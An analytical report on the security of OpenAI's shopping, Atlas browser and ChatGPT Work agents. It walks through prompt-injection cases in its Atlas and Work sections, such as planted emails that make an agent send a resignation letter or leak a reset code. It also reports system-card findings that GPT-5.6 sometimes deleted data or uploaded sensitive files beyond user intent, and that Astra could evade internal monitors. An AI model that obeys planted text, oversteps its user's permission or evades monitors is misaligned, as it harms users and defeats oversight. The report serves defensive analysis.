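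The "Allow all actions" setting for connected apps may be an exception. If OpenAI offers it for an app that can take payment, ChatGPT could place an order through that app without asking again. Few apps could take payment in the months after Instant Checkout ended, so there were probably few chances to order this way.

OpenAI intends eventually to let wallet users hand over purchases entirely, within limits they set in advance on spending, product categories or time periods. The first release does not include this option. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that these purchases would have additional safeguards based on the biometric checks and authorization records.

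For routine purchases, such a limit could be better than repeated confirmations. Someone who approves the same grocery order every week will soon stop reading it, while a cap of $100 a week applies even when they aren't paying attention. But a cap only limits the cost of a mistake. An agent could still spend the full $100 on the wrong groceries, or follow planted instructions to buy other products. Fowler had asked only what the eggs would cost, and the resulting $31.43 order would have been within most people's grocery budgets.

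## The Atlas browser, October 2025: acting inside the user's own logins

Instant Checkout let people buy things without giving an agent access to their shop accounts. On October 21, 2025, three weeks after its launch, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a free Mac web browser whose agent could use those accounts. Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could turn on a preview of agent mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes this mode as the ChatGPT agent from July, made faster and built into the browser.

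Operator and ChatGPT agent used a remote browser, so someone who wanted help with their email, calendar and a supermarket order first had to log in to three sites there. Atlas's agent worked in the user's own browser and could use any of those sites where the user was already signed in.

This removed one of the main annoyances of the earlier agents. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that he hadn't used the agent much while it ran only in the cloud. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Cloud Compute Atlas* and agrees. Mowshowitz had given up on ChatGPT agent because starting new cloud sessions and watching them took as much time as the agent saved.

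### What cookies let the agent reach

After a user logs in with a password, a website usually stores a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, so the site treats those requests as coming from the user. Anyone who has the cookie can often use the account without the password. When OpenAI later retired Atlas, it warned former users in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* not to share their cookie files.

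In logged-in mode, the Atlas agent could use sites where the user had already signed in. In logged-out mode, it did not use the existing cookies, so it was not signed in to those sites.

The difference matters most when an attack succeeds. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), one example is a user who asks for help with vacation research, during which the agent reads a review containing planted instructions. If the agent followed them, OpenAI's descriptions of the two modes imply roughly these results:

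| What the planted instruction asks for | Logged-in mode | Logged-out mode |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a worse apartment | Possible | Possible |
| Send the attacker what the user wrote in the request | Possible | Possible |
| Find bank statements in the user's webmail and forward them | Possible, though the agent should ask before sending | The agent reaches a login page |
| Order goods with a card saved in a shop account | Possible, though the agent should ask before paying | The agent reaches a login page |
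| Delete files in cloud storage | Possible | The agent reaches a login page |
| Copy the passwords saved in the browser | Blocked | Blocked |
| Open a document stored on the user's computer | Blocked | Blocked |

Logged-out mode keeps the agent from reaching most of the user's private data, which is one part of the lethal trifecta, and it works even if the model fails to recognize an attack. That makes it the strongest safeguard in Atlas, but it also rules out many of the tasks that made an agent in the user's own browser attractive.

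Logged-out mode may also have left the agent with access to details of the user's past browsing. Atlas had an optional feature called browser memories, which stored details from the sites a user visited. OpenAI's help page *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* says the agent could draw on these memories if the user had enabled them, but does not specify whether logged-out mode prevented this. Someone who had been reading about an illness and wanted to keep that private would have been wise to turn off browser memories as well.

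### The default mode and site-by-site approval

OpenAI did not state in its launch post, release notes or help page which mode the agent used by default. There is weak evidence that it was logged-in mode. The help page describes logged-out mode as something users "can also" choose, and a TechRadar reviewer wrote that users could "opt out" of giving ChatGPT access to their logged-in pages.

A test for Ars Technica is consistent with this. In *We let OpenAI's "Agent Mode" surf the web for us*, Orland (2025) asked the agent to look through his work emails without naming an email service. The agent found Gmail by itself and distinguished his work account from his personal one, both open in tabs. He doesn't mention having to grant access. But PPC Land reports that at the launch event OpenAI presented the mode as the user's decision, so Atlas may have offered the choice at the start of a task.

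OpenAI should have documented whether the Atlas agent started in logged-in or logged-out mode by default, because many people never change a default setting. TIME's *5 Things to Know Before Using an AI Browser* reported that Pranav Vishnu, the product lead for Atlas, recommended that users "start with logged-out mode" and give the agent only the access a task required. If the agent started in logged-in mode, OpenAI's default was the opposite of what he advised.

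Users who followed his advice could still let the agent into particular accounts, but in logged-out mode it needed their specific approval for each one. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* describes a per-site control over whether the agent used the person's account or just the public pages. For example, a user could have the agent compare hotels while logged out, then approve access only to the site where they wanted to book. The agent would have no access to their email or bank accounts, much as in the remote browser.

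A separate switch in the address bar hid a page's contents from ChatGPT altogether.

### The limits at launch

In the release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company listed what the agent could not do:

- run code in the browser, download files or install extensions;
- open other apps or the files on the user's computer;
- use saved passwords or autofill data, the details a browser stores for filling in forms;
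- read or write ChatGPT memories.

OpenAI kept watch mode for certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks. OpenAI had trained it to ask before "many important actions".

Some of the limits on the agent in Atlas were stricter than those on ChatGPT agent, which had a terminal and could download files. ChatGPT agent ran on a virtual computer, where a harmful program could have damaged little that belonged to the user. In Atlas, the same program could have run on the user's own Mac. OpenAI therefore removed some of the agent's tools when it gave the agent access to more accounts.

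The limits protected the user's computer and stored passwords better than the user's accounts. An agent barred from autofill could not enter a card number saved in the browser, but it could still pay with a card saved in a shop account. Geoffrey Fowler had to log Operator in to Instacart before it could buy his eggs. An Atlas user who shopped there regularly would probably have been logged in already, leaving the confirmation as the main protection against an unwanted order.

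OpenAI published no new test scores for the Atlas agent with its launch post. It referred readers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, which had failed a third of the tests in which an attacker tried to make it fetch and leak private data.

Early users got mixed results from watch mode. When Willison tried the agent on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online banking site, it kept working after he switched to another application. On Gmail, Orland saw a warning that "ChatGPT will only work while you view the tab." These trials are too few to show how many sites watch mode covered, but it apparently missed a bank, the type of site OpenAI gave as an example.

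Even when watch mode worked, it could check only whether the tab was on screen. Orland said that he could play a game on another device while he waited.

When Orland told the agent to follow a radio station's broadcast on a directory site, it also asked permission to continue on the station's own site. Before he noticed the request, an ad for a video game had replaced the link, and the agent clicked the ad by accident. It soon recovered, and nothing bad happened, but an ad can carry a stranger's text to an agent on a page that its user trusts.

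### OpenAI's warnings and Stuckey's statement

OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user was logged in. It said that, despite thousands of hours of testing, its safeguards "will not stop every attack". Vishnu said on the launch livestream that sharing a browser with ChatGPT posed "an entirely new set of risks". Atlas also displayed the warning when users turned on agent mode.

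On launch day, Willison complained in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the main defense seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. The next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, published a longer statement, most of which Willison quotes in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to put significant time and money into it. He said OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, added overlapping safeguards, and built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Willison liked the last measure best. OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users and then protect everyone, although the protection comes too late for the first victims.

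Stuckey recommended logged-out mode whenever a task didn't require the user's accounts. He considered logged-in mode most appropriate for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites", such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. He also advised against broad requests, as OpenAI does on its help page for ChatGPT agent.

Willison objected that this left security decisions to users, which he considered unfair to almost anyone. The advice is also hard to apply because the danger depends on who wrote the text on the page, and users often can't check that before the agent reads it. A user may reasonably trust Gmail, but anyone can send them an email, and a reputable shop may publish reviews by strangers.

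Stuckey wanted people eventually to trust the agent with their browser as they would trust their most competent and security-aware colleague. Willison replied that he could let a friend use his logged-in browser because the friend, unlike an AI system, would face social consequences for abusing his trust.

### Whether Atlas removed the barriers between websites

Browsers normally keep websites apart, so code on a shop's page can't read a bank's page open in another tab. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, argued that Atlas's agent undermined this protection because it was a trusted user with permission to see and act on every site. In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI's Atlas browser promises ultimate convenience* (2025), he described a shopping page with invisible instructions that make the agent collect details from an open medical portal or a draft email.

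The browser's barriers would not stop this attack, because the shop's code never accesses the medical portal. The agent reads both pages, as the user could, and carries the information from one to the other, so the attacker doesn't need a password.

Gal's argument is convincing for logged-in mode. His argument that autofill is another way to attack the agent is less convincing, because OpenAI had barred the agent from using autofill data. He also gave little attention to logged-out mode, which would prevent the scenario in his medical example unless the user had approved access to the portal.

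OpenAI responded to this kind of criticism by saying that users could choose to give the agent less access. It told them to "weigh the tradeoffs" when deciding what to give the agent, and it offered a logged-out mode, page visibility controls and optional browser memories. Parents could turn off agent mode for their children. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was relying on users not to take stupid risks, and he supported offering such products to people who understood the risks.

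Letting users choose whether the agent can use their logins works well for someone comparing hotels. It works less well for someone who wants help with their inbox, because the agent needs the login to be useful and that same access makes it dangerous. Even then, the agent rarely needs access to the user's bank, medical portal and cloud storage as well. OpenAI had already built site-by-site approval, which could have kept those accounts closed by default.

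Gal also called for independent security audits and clearer rules on who is liable when an attacker manipulates an agent. He wanted OpenAI to prove that its safeguards could withstand determined attackers, which it had not done in its launch post.

### Attacks that outsiders reported

Researchers and users began reporting problems within days of the launch.

| Date of report | Reported consequence | What OpenAI did |
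|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2025 | A malicious page could tamper with the user's clipboard | Gave the agent a separate clipboard on October 28 |
| October 27, 2025 | A malformed web address could cause unauthorized actions | Recorded no specific fix in its release notes through March 10, 2026 |
| By October 28, 2025 | An attacker could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory | Disputed that researchers had found a first vulnerability in Atlas |
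| December 2, 2025 | An attacker could see browsing history and control tabs | Had already fixed the flaw by October 28 |

Fortune (2025) reported the clipboard demonstration. OpenAI did not connect its change to the report, but the timing suggests the change was a response. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) records the problem with web addresses.

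The security company LayerX claimed that an attacker could put instructions into ChatGPT's memory. According to Datamation's *OpenAI Atlas Browser Security Flaw Lets Hackers Attack* (2025), those instructions could survive a restart and follow the user to another device. If so, banning the agent from using ChatGPT memories was not enough, because an attacker could reach them another way. The Stack's *AI browsers off to a rocky start with OpenAI Atlas security issues* reports that OpenAI denied the claim.

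The history and tabs flaw is the best documented of the four, and it was an ordinary software bug rather than a prompt injection. The security company Hacktron AI called it critical and claimed that attackers could also steal login tokens. The official record, NIST's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), mentions only history and tabs and includes OpenAI's medium severity score of 6.0 out of 10. It also identifies the Atlas version that fixed the flaw, which has a lower number than the version OpenAI released on October 28.

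None of these reports shows that a criminal had robbed an Atlas user. On November 7, OpenAI said it had "not yet seen significant adoption" of prompt injection by attackers. That suggests the immediate risk was fairly low, but attackers would gain more from the technique as more people gave agents access to their accounts.

### Training an AI to attack the agent

On December 22, 2025, OpenAI announced a security update to Atlas that followed from its own search for new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI model that the company had trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and learns from its successes and failures. For each attack, the process works like this:

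1. The attacking model writes a possible injection, such as a malicious email.
2. A simulator runs Atlas's agent as if it had come across that email during a task.
3. The simulator returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacking model uses the record to revise the email and tries again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version.

OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent on the attacks that had worked, concentrating on those the current version failed to resist. It also used the records to improve its monitors and other safeguards.

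The third step gives OpenAI an advantage over criminals, because OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning. An outside attacker may see only that an attempt failed, while OpenAI's model also receives the reasoning, which can show how close the agent came to obeying. The method can also produce new attacks for as long as OpenAI pays for the computing, a clear improvement on the 31 fixed scenarios the company had used for Operator.

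According to OpenAI, the attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. Some got the agent to carry out harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

In the published example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The inbox contains a malicious email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent reads the email, treats the instructions as the user's, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

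The agent should have asked for confirmation before sending the letter, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. If it didn't, the attack bypassed the confirmation step as well as the model's training. If it did, someone must have approved the letter, and a user expecting a routine out-of-office message might well have done so without reading it.

OpenAI gave every Atlas user the retrained agent but did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, or how the new version performed against human attackers who had played no part in the training. The post is good evidence that OpenAI was finding and fixing serious weaknesses, but users cannot estimate from it how much safer the agent had become.

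OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but hoped to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive. Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that this raised the question of whether agents could ever operate safely across the open web. OpenAI again recommended logged-out mode for tasks that didn't require an account.

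### How the agent changed by March 2026

OpenAI's release notes through March 10, 2026 do not record the removal of any launch limit, but several smaller changes affected what the agent could reach or how long it worked.

| Date | Change | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | The agent got its own clipboard | Lower |
| December 18, 2025 | Users could create several browser profiles, each with its own cookies | Lower, for users who kept a separate profile for the agent |
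| January 15, 2026 | Users could import cookies from Chrome | Higher in logged-in mode |
| February 4, 2026 | Fewer users accidentally sent ordinary chat messages to the agent | Slightly lower |
| February 24, 2026 | The agent became more persistent on repetitive tasks | Higher on tasks with a lot of untrusted text |

At launch, people could import their bookmarks, passwords and browsing history into Atlas, but OpenAI did not list cookies as something they could import. New users therefore had to sign in to their accounts again, so the agent gained access to those accounts gradually. After the January change, someone could transfer many of their logins from Chrome in one step, possibly including accounts they had forgotten were open. This made switching browsers easier, but it also let the agent reach many more accounts from the first day.

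In February 2026, OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features in Atlas. OpenAI said in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would remove a label once security advances had sufficiently reduced the risk for general use, but it did not say how much reduction would be sufficient.

Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had reduced the agent's "laziness". Orland had run into this problem in October, when the agent collected 12 contacts in seven minutes and stopped long before reading all 164 emails in his search results. As an example of the improvement, OpenAI described an agent that could go through hundreds of emails and extract the action items.

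The agent needed no new permission for this, but stopping early had limited how much untrusted text it read. If one email in 1,000 contained a planted instruction, an agent that stopped after 20 emails would encounter one about 2 percent of the time (1 − 0.999^20), while one that read 300 would do so about 26 percent of the time. Extracting action items is at least a narrower request than handling everything. Watch mode on Gmail required the user to keep the tab in view throughout, but few people will pay close attention while an agent reads 300 emails.

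## ChatGPT Work and the cloud browser, 2026: what replaced Atlas and ChatGPT agent

The agent in Atlas could use the user's logins, but it could not download a file, open a document on the computer or operate another program. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can do all three in the ChatGPT desktop app, and announced that it would close Atlas. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that acts across the user's apps and files and can work on a project for hours. ChatGPT Work uses technology from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which more than a million people were already using for work other than software development.

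According to Hall's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*, James Sun of OpenAI gave August 9 as the target date for ending Atlas. That left users about 30 days to save their bookmarks. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads and account login support among the improvements in the replacement, and gives no safety reason for the closure. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026) links the decision to April remarks by Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, about ending side quests and fragmented interfaces.

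ChatGPT agent disappeared with less explanation. OpenAI put a notice at the top of the agent's help page saying that it "is no longer available" and directing users to Work. Subscribers reported in July that they could no longer find agent mode, in a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*. One wrote that support staff kept asking for the same troubleshooting steps, and another asked why OpenAI didn't tell people that it was moving them to Work.

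### One agent, three browsers

Work's access depends on where the user opens it. On the web, it can use uploaded files, web information and connected tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education*. In the desktop app, it may also use approved files, programs and browsers on the user's computer.

On the web and on phones, Work uses the cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, as Operator's browser did. The desktop app has a built-in browser where the user and the agent see the same page. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists support for sign-in, downloads, extensions, password management and autofill. Like the cloud browser, the built-in browser keeps its own cookies, so it starts without the user's existing logins.

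For tasks that need those logins, OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension, which it already offered to Codex users in June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* gives Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce as examples of sites to use it on. The extension is the closest successor to logged-in mode in Atlas, so OpenAI kept Atlas's most sensitive permission when it closed the browser. During installation, Chrome may ask users to let the extension read and change all their data on all websites. OpenAI's own software imposes the narrower limits, such as asking the user before each new site.

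Unlike the Atlas agent, Codex can use relevant saved memories in Chrome if the user has turned on its memory setting. It can also request the user's browsing history, which may include activity from other signed-in devices. OpenAI warns that a malicious page could increase the risk of Codex copying this history somewhere unintended, and it requires Codex to ask for permission each time it requests the history.

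The desktop app also includes Computer Use, which lets the agent click, type and move files in other programs while the user does something else. More recently, OpenAI added site tools, which let a website offer actions directly to the agent through a proposed standard called WebMCP. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT finds these tools automatically, but each works only on the page that provides it, and users can turn the feature off.

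ChatGPT often chooses which app or browser to use by itself. Each has its own logins and approval settings, so clearing the cloud browser's cookies does not affect the accounts a user has open in Chrome.

OpenAI also made Work available to more people than ChatGPT agent or Atlas. ChatGPT agent required a paid plan and Atlas ran on the Mac, whereas the new desktop app offers Work on every plan, including the free one, on Mac and Windows. The cloud browser is still limited to plans above Go, the cheapest paid plan. Users can keep the old desktop app as ChatGPT Classic, which still receives security patches, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*.

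### Tasks that a stranger can start

Users could already schedule ChatGPT agent to repeat a task daily, weekly or monthly. Work's Scheduled Tasks can also start when an event occurs. One of OpenAI's examples is a task that updates a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email.

This means someone other than the user can decide when the agent runs. If the task responds to any email with feedback in it, a stranger can start a run by sending one, and can choose some of the text the agent will read. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit, but one who knows or guesses that such a task exists can send 20 differently worded emails in an afternoon.

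OpenAI's launch post also describes Work using new Slack and Microsoft Teams messages to update documents and sharing important changes with the team. That task has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The risk is fairly low if only trusted colleagues can post in the channels, and much higher if customers can.

### What OpenAI kept, dropped and added

The table compares Work with the two products it replaced.

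| | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Atlas agent, October 2025 | Work with the cloud browser, November 2026 | Work in the desktop app, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Yes, to its virtual computer | No | Not documented | Yes, and it may ask before saving |
| Files on the user's computer | No | No | Only files the user uploads | Yes |
| Other programs on the user's computer | No | No | No | Yes, through Computer Use |
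| Logins | The user logs in during takeover | The user's existing logins, or none in logged-out mode | The user signs in through a secure form | Separate logins in the built-in browser, existing ones in Chrome |
| Work while the user is away | Yes, except on watch-mode sites | Yes, except on watch-mode sites | Yes, even with the user's devices off | Yes, in the background |
| Permission to visit a new website | Not documented | Needed only for account access in logged-out mode | Needed by default | Needed by default |
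| Confirmation of important actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watch mode | On certain sites | On certain sites | Not documented | Not documented |

The largest expansion was on the desktop. Work could download files and access local files on the user's computer. To limit what the agent could do, OpenAI relied on approvals and a sandbox, a fixed boundary around the files and network resources the agent can reach.

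Work also runs for longer than Atlas did. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, and that OpenAI claims to have solved this problem.

OpenAI seems to have dropped watch mode. The November 2026 edition of its guide, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, explains that a task can continue after the user closes their computer or turns off their phone. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. The guide doesn't mention pausing because the user has stopped watching, even on a bank's website. OpenAI may have decided that its other safeguards were now good enough, but it didn't discuss the change in its launch post.

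The cloud browser partly makes up for this by asking for permission to visit each new website. In the dinner-reservation attack, it should by default ask the user before opening the attacker's website, and most people would wonder why a restaurant search needed that site.

However, the attacker could tell the agent to post the password reset code as a comment on the restaurant site, which the user has already approved. Permission to visit a site doesn't limit what the agent may send there. The user would then depend on the agent to recognize that it needs their confirmation before posting the comment.

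### How the login came back

At launch, the cloud browser had much tighter limits than the agent it replaced. According to the July edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could open only public pages. It could check whether a restaurant had a free table, but it could not accept passwords, sign in to websites or complete payments. A task stopped when it reached a login page, so users could not have it look up their electricity bill, for example.

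Former users of ChatGPT agent soon noticed that Work could not use pages behind a login. One wrote in the forum thread that Work could open LinkedIn but could not get past the login, because the user had no way to take over. Another logged in to a test site by hand, but Work still refused to operate the page. When asked why, it answered that its browser controls barred it from authenticated pages. Models often describe their own restrictions inaccurately, but this answer matches OpenAI's guide.

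By November, OpenAI had added sign-in and takeover. Notebookcheck pointed out that the company's documentation had ruled out logins only shortly before. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it now pauses and a second model checks the page for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the address and a preview, then enters a username, a password and any security code in a form. The username and password go straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says the agent's model can't see them and ChatGPT doesn't store them.

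MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a test the day after the release. The reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac, where takeover froze or the login panel failed to appear. On an iPhone, he easily signed in to a simple site and solved a CAPTCHA by hand on another. The agent then collected the data he wanted, and he could use both logins from his Mac. So OpenAI had restored the missing permission, but it did not yet work reliably. Some sites also block automated browsers, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser identifies itself through Web Bot Auth.

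The form improves on Operator, where an early reviewer sent a login code through the chat. But as Notebookcheck put it, "The password is not the problem," because a planted instruction can still misuse a signed-in account.

Later tasks can also use the session until it expires or the user deletes the site's cookies. Someone who signs in to a utility company on Monday and a shop on Tuesday may still be signed in to both when the agent reads a stranger's web page on Wednesday. After a few months, the cloud browser could hold nearly as many logins as Atlas did. The user will at least have signed in to each site deliberately, which wasn't true of logins imported from Chrome.

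### Who approves what

OpenAI's current settings let users replace their own approval with a second model's, or remove it altogether. The defaults are stricter.

| What the agent wants to do | Default | Looser options |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new site in the cloud browser | Ask the user | A model reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe, or the agent may open every site |
| Open a new site in Chrome | Ask the user | Always allow one site, or all sites |
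| Read browsing history in Chrome | Ask the user every time | None |
| Go beyond its workspace on the computer | Ask the user | A model reviews the request, or the agent has full access |
| Act through a connected app on a personal account | Approve low-risk actions automatically | Allow all actions, for some apps and accounts |
| Make a payment or booking in the cloud browser | Ask the user | None documented |

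OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, describes the three modes for local work. In "Ask for approval", the agent can read and edit files in its current workspace and run routine commands, but it has to ask before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. "Auto-review" keeps the same boundary but sends those requests to a model instead of the user. "Full access" lets the agent edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, without approval.

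Only the first mode is available from the start. Users have to enable the other two in the settings and then select one for a chat, so they are unlikely to grant full access by accident. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* compares handing over this control to giving ChatGPT power of attorney over the computer.

In its launch post, OpenAI describes auto-review as another layer of protection for organizations, in which its most advanced models check important actions before they happen. In the desktop setting, the model makes a decision that the user would otherwise make. That could still be safer, because users can get tired of reading requests. But an attacker may be able to fool both the agent and the reviewing model. OpenAI warns in the settings that auto-review can make mistakes, but doesn't give an error rate.

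The strictest setting is awkward for overnight work because an agent that needs a new website must wait until the user wakes up to approve it. A user who finds several unfinished tasks in the morning will be tempted to let a model approve the sites, or to allow all of them, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. The restriction on consequential actions is more robust because a payment still needs separate confirmation on an allowed website, but that confirmation depends on the model asking for it.

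### How often the models ask, and when they go too far

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the day Work launched, reports how often the three models in the family asked for confirmation before acting in tests. Sol, the most capable, asked before 98 percent of financial transactions and 99 percent of high-stakes communications, and in 93 percent of cases in a general test. GPT-5.5, its predecessor, scored 100, 98 and 94 percent.

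ChatGPT agent scored 100, 99.9 and 91 percent in similarly named tests in 2025. OpenAI did not include it in the new comparison and may have changed the cases or the grading since then, so the small differences mean little. Nothing in the scores suggests that confirmations became much more reliable, yet users depend on confirmations more now that the agent can work unattended in a signed-in account. At 93 percent, Sol would fail to ask for confirmation in about one of every 14 cases where it should.

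OpenAI puts the rules for when the model should ask the user for permission in the model's standing instructions, which it can update quickly without retraining the model. Developers who use the model in their own products can set some of these rules.

OpenAI also reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although it did so rarely. In coding work, the model sometimes treated anything the user had not clearly prohibited as allowed. OpenAI's examples of serious misbehavior include deleting data from cloud storage without approval and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. It advised people using GPT-5.6 as a coding agent to supervise it, particularly on long tasks. This warning fits poorly with the launch post from the same day, which promoted Work as an agent that could continue for hours while its user was away.

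The advice is about coding, but Work uses the same models and much of the same technology, and on the desktop it can also edit files. Someone preparing slides does give the agent fewer chances to do damage. In a test where a user's changes were in the model's way, Sol avoided overwriting them 83 percent of the time, against 88 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had stopped giving the model extra instructions to be cautious because it wanted the model to act more autonomously. Counting only runs in which the model also completed the task correctly, both scored 44 percent.

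### Prompt injection results in 2026

In OpenAI's tests, its 2026 models resisted a much higher percentage of prompt injection attacks than GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | 64.9 | 99.8 | 100 | Test dropped |
| Stronger attacks through search and function calls | 42.3 | 69.7 | 91.0 | Test dropped |
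| Indirect attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | Not reported | Not reported | 96.23 | 99.79 |

OpenAI added Sol's result in the last row on August 3, after the launch. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to break its other models' defenses. When GPT-Red hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and files, it succeeded against Sol 3.77 percent of the time. When it typed its attack directly into the chat as the user, it succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time. The first figure matters more for Work because its users want it to read other people's text.

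GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. It got Vendy to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

These results can't be compared directly with those of 2025. ChatGPT agent ignored 95 percent of irrelevant instructions on web pages, close to Sol's 96.23 percent, but human red teamers found those attacks, while GPT-Red wrote the new ones. The prompt-injection section of the July card also has no test of fetching and leaking private data, on which ChatGPT agent had done worst, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed that weakness.

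Comparisons within the table are sounder, because OpenAI ran the same test on every model in a given row. TechRepublic also reports that a technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought worked more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against Sol. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train Sol's defenses. Sol may do worse against an attacker that uses different methods, and TechRepublic wanted independent tests.

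Suppose a task starts whenever an email arrives, and each malicious email has a 3.77 percent chance of success. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 20 emails would succeed at least once about 54 percent of the time (1 − 0.9623^20). Most criminals probably write less effective attacks than GPT-Red does, and OpenAI's other safeguards might stop some attacks that work on the model. The risk is still a good reason to keep event-triggered tasks away from sensitive accounts.

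GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resists indirect attacks much better than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) implies that these attacks succeeded 0.21 percent of the time, about one-eighteenth of Sol's rate. Under the same assumptions, an attacker who sent 20 emails would succeed about 4 percent of the time. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or get around controls. It added monitoring for such behavior whenever people use Astra with tools, but found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to.

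OpenAI dropped the two older injection tests at this point because recent models had scored nearly perfectly on them. That is a sensible reason to replace a test, but it means the table covering GPT-5.1 to Astra has no injection score for outsiders to consult.

How much of this protects a user depends on which model runs the task. On August 6, OpenAI gave ordinary ChatGPT conversations an updated version of Sol, but Work still used the July version, according to the accompanying system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The card's perfect connector score therefore came from a different model than the one then handling people's files. Dots, the always-on personal agents that OpenAI added to the Astra card on September 29, run on Astra.

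## What administrators can switch off in organizations

Someone who uses ChatGPT Work on a personal account can let a model approve the agent's requests, or remove approval altogether. An employee may not have that choice, because companies and universities use ChatGPT through a workspace, a shared account whose administrators decide which features members get. The main workspace plans are Enterprise, Edu (for schools and universities), and Business, which a company can buy online by itself.

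### The switches for ChatGPT agent

When ChatGPT agent reached Enterprise workspaces in August 2025, it was off until a workspace owner turned it on. The owner could then limit it to certain roles, which are sets of permissions that an owner assigns to groups of members. A company could, for example, give the agent to its market researchers but not to its payroll staff. OpenAI had started rolling out custom roles on July 17, the day it launched the agent.

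The agent could use only the apps that workspace owners had enabled. According to OpenAI, it could not read apps "with sync", which index a company's files in advance, but it could read the same files through the ordinary Google Drive app if the owner had also enabled that.

From September 4, owners could also ask OpenAI to block websites for the agent, either one exact domain or a domain and all its subdomains. They had to go through their account manager or the support team and could not block a site themselves. A blocklist is weak against prompt injection, because an attacker can register a new domain or post a comment on a site the company trusts. A list of allowed sites would have been stronger, but OpenAI's help page for the agent doesn't mention one.

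### What the logs left out

Organizations can use the Compliance API to copy records of their ChatGPT use into their own legal and security software. OpenAI built the API to help customers in regulated industries, such as finance and healthcare, meet logging and audit requirements.

The records for ChatGPT agent included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, such as what it did on its virtual computer or what it requested from an app. If the dinner-reservation attack had happened to an employee, the log would have included the request for a restaurant and the recommendation, but not the malicious comment, the search of the employee's Gmail or the address to which the agent sent the reset code.

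OpenAI kept some of this evidence, including the agent's screenshots and browsing history, until the user deleted the conversation. An investigator who acted quickly might have been able to reconstruct the attack, but a company should not have to depend on an employee keeping an old chat.

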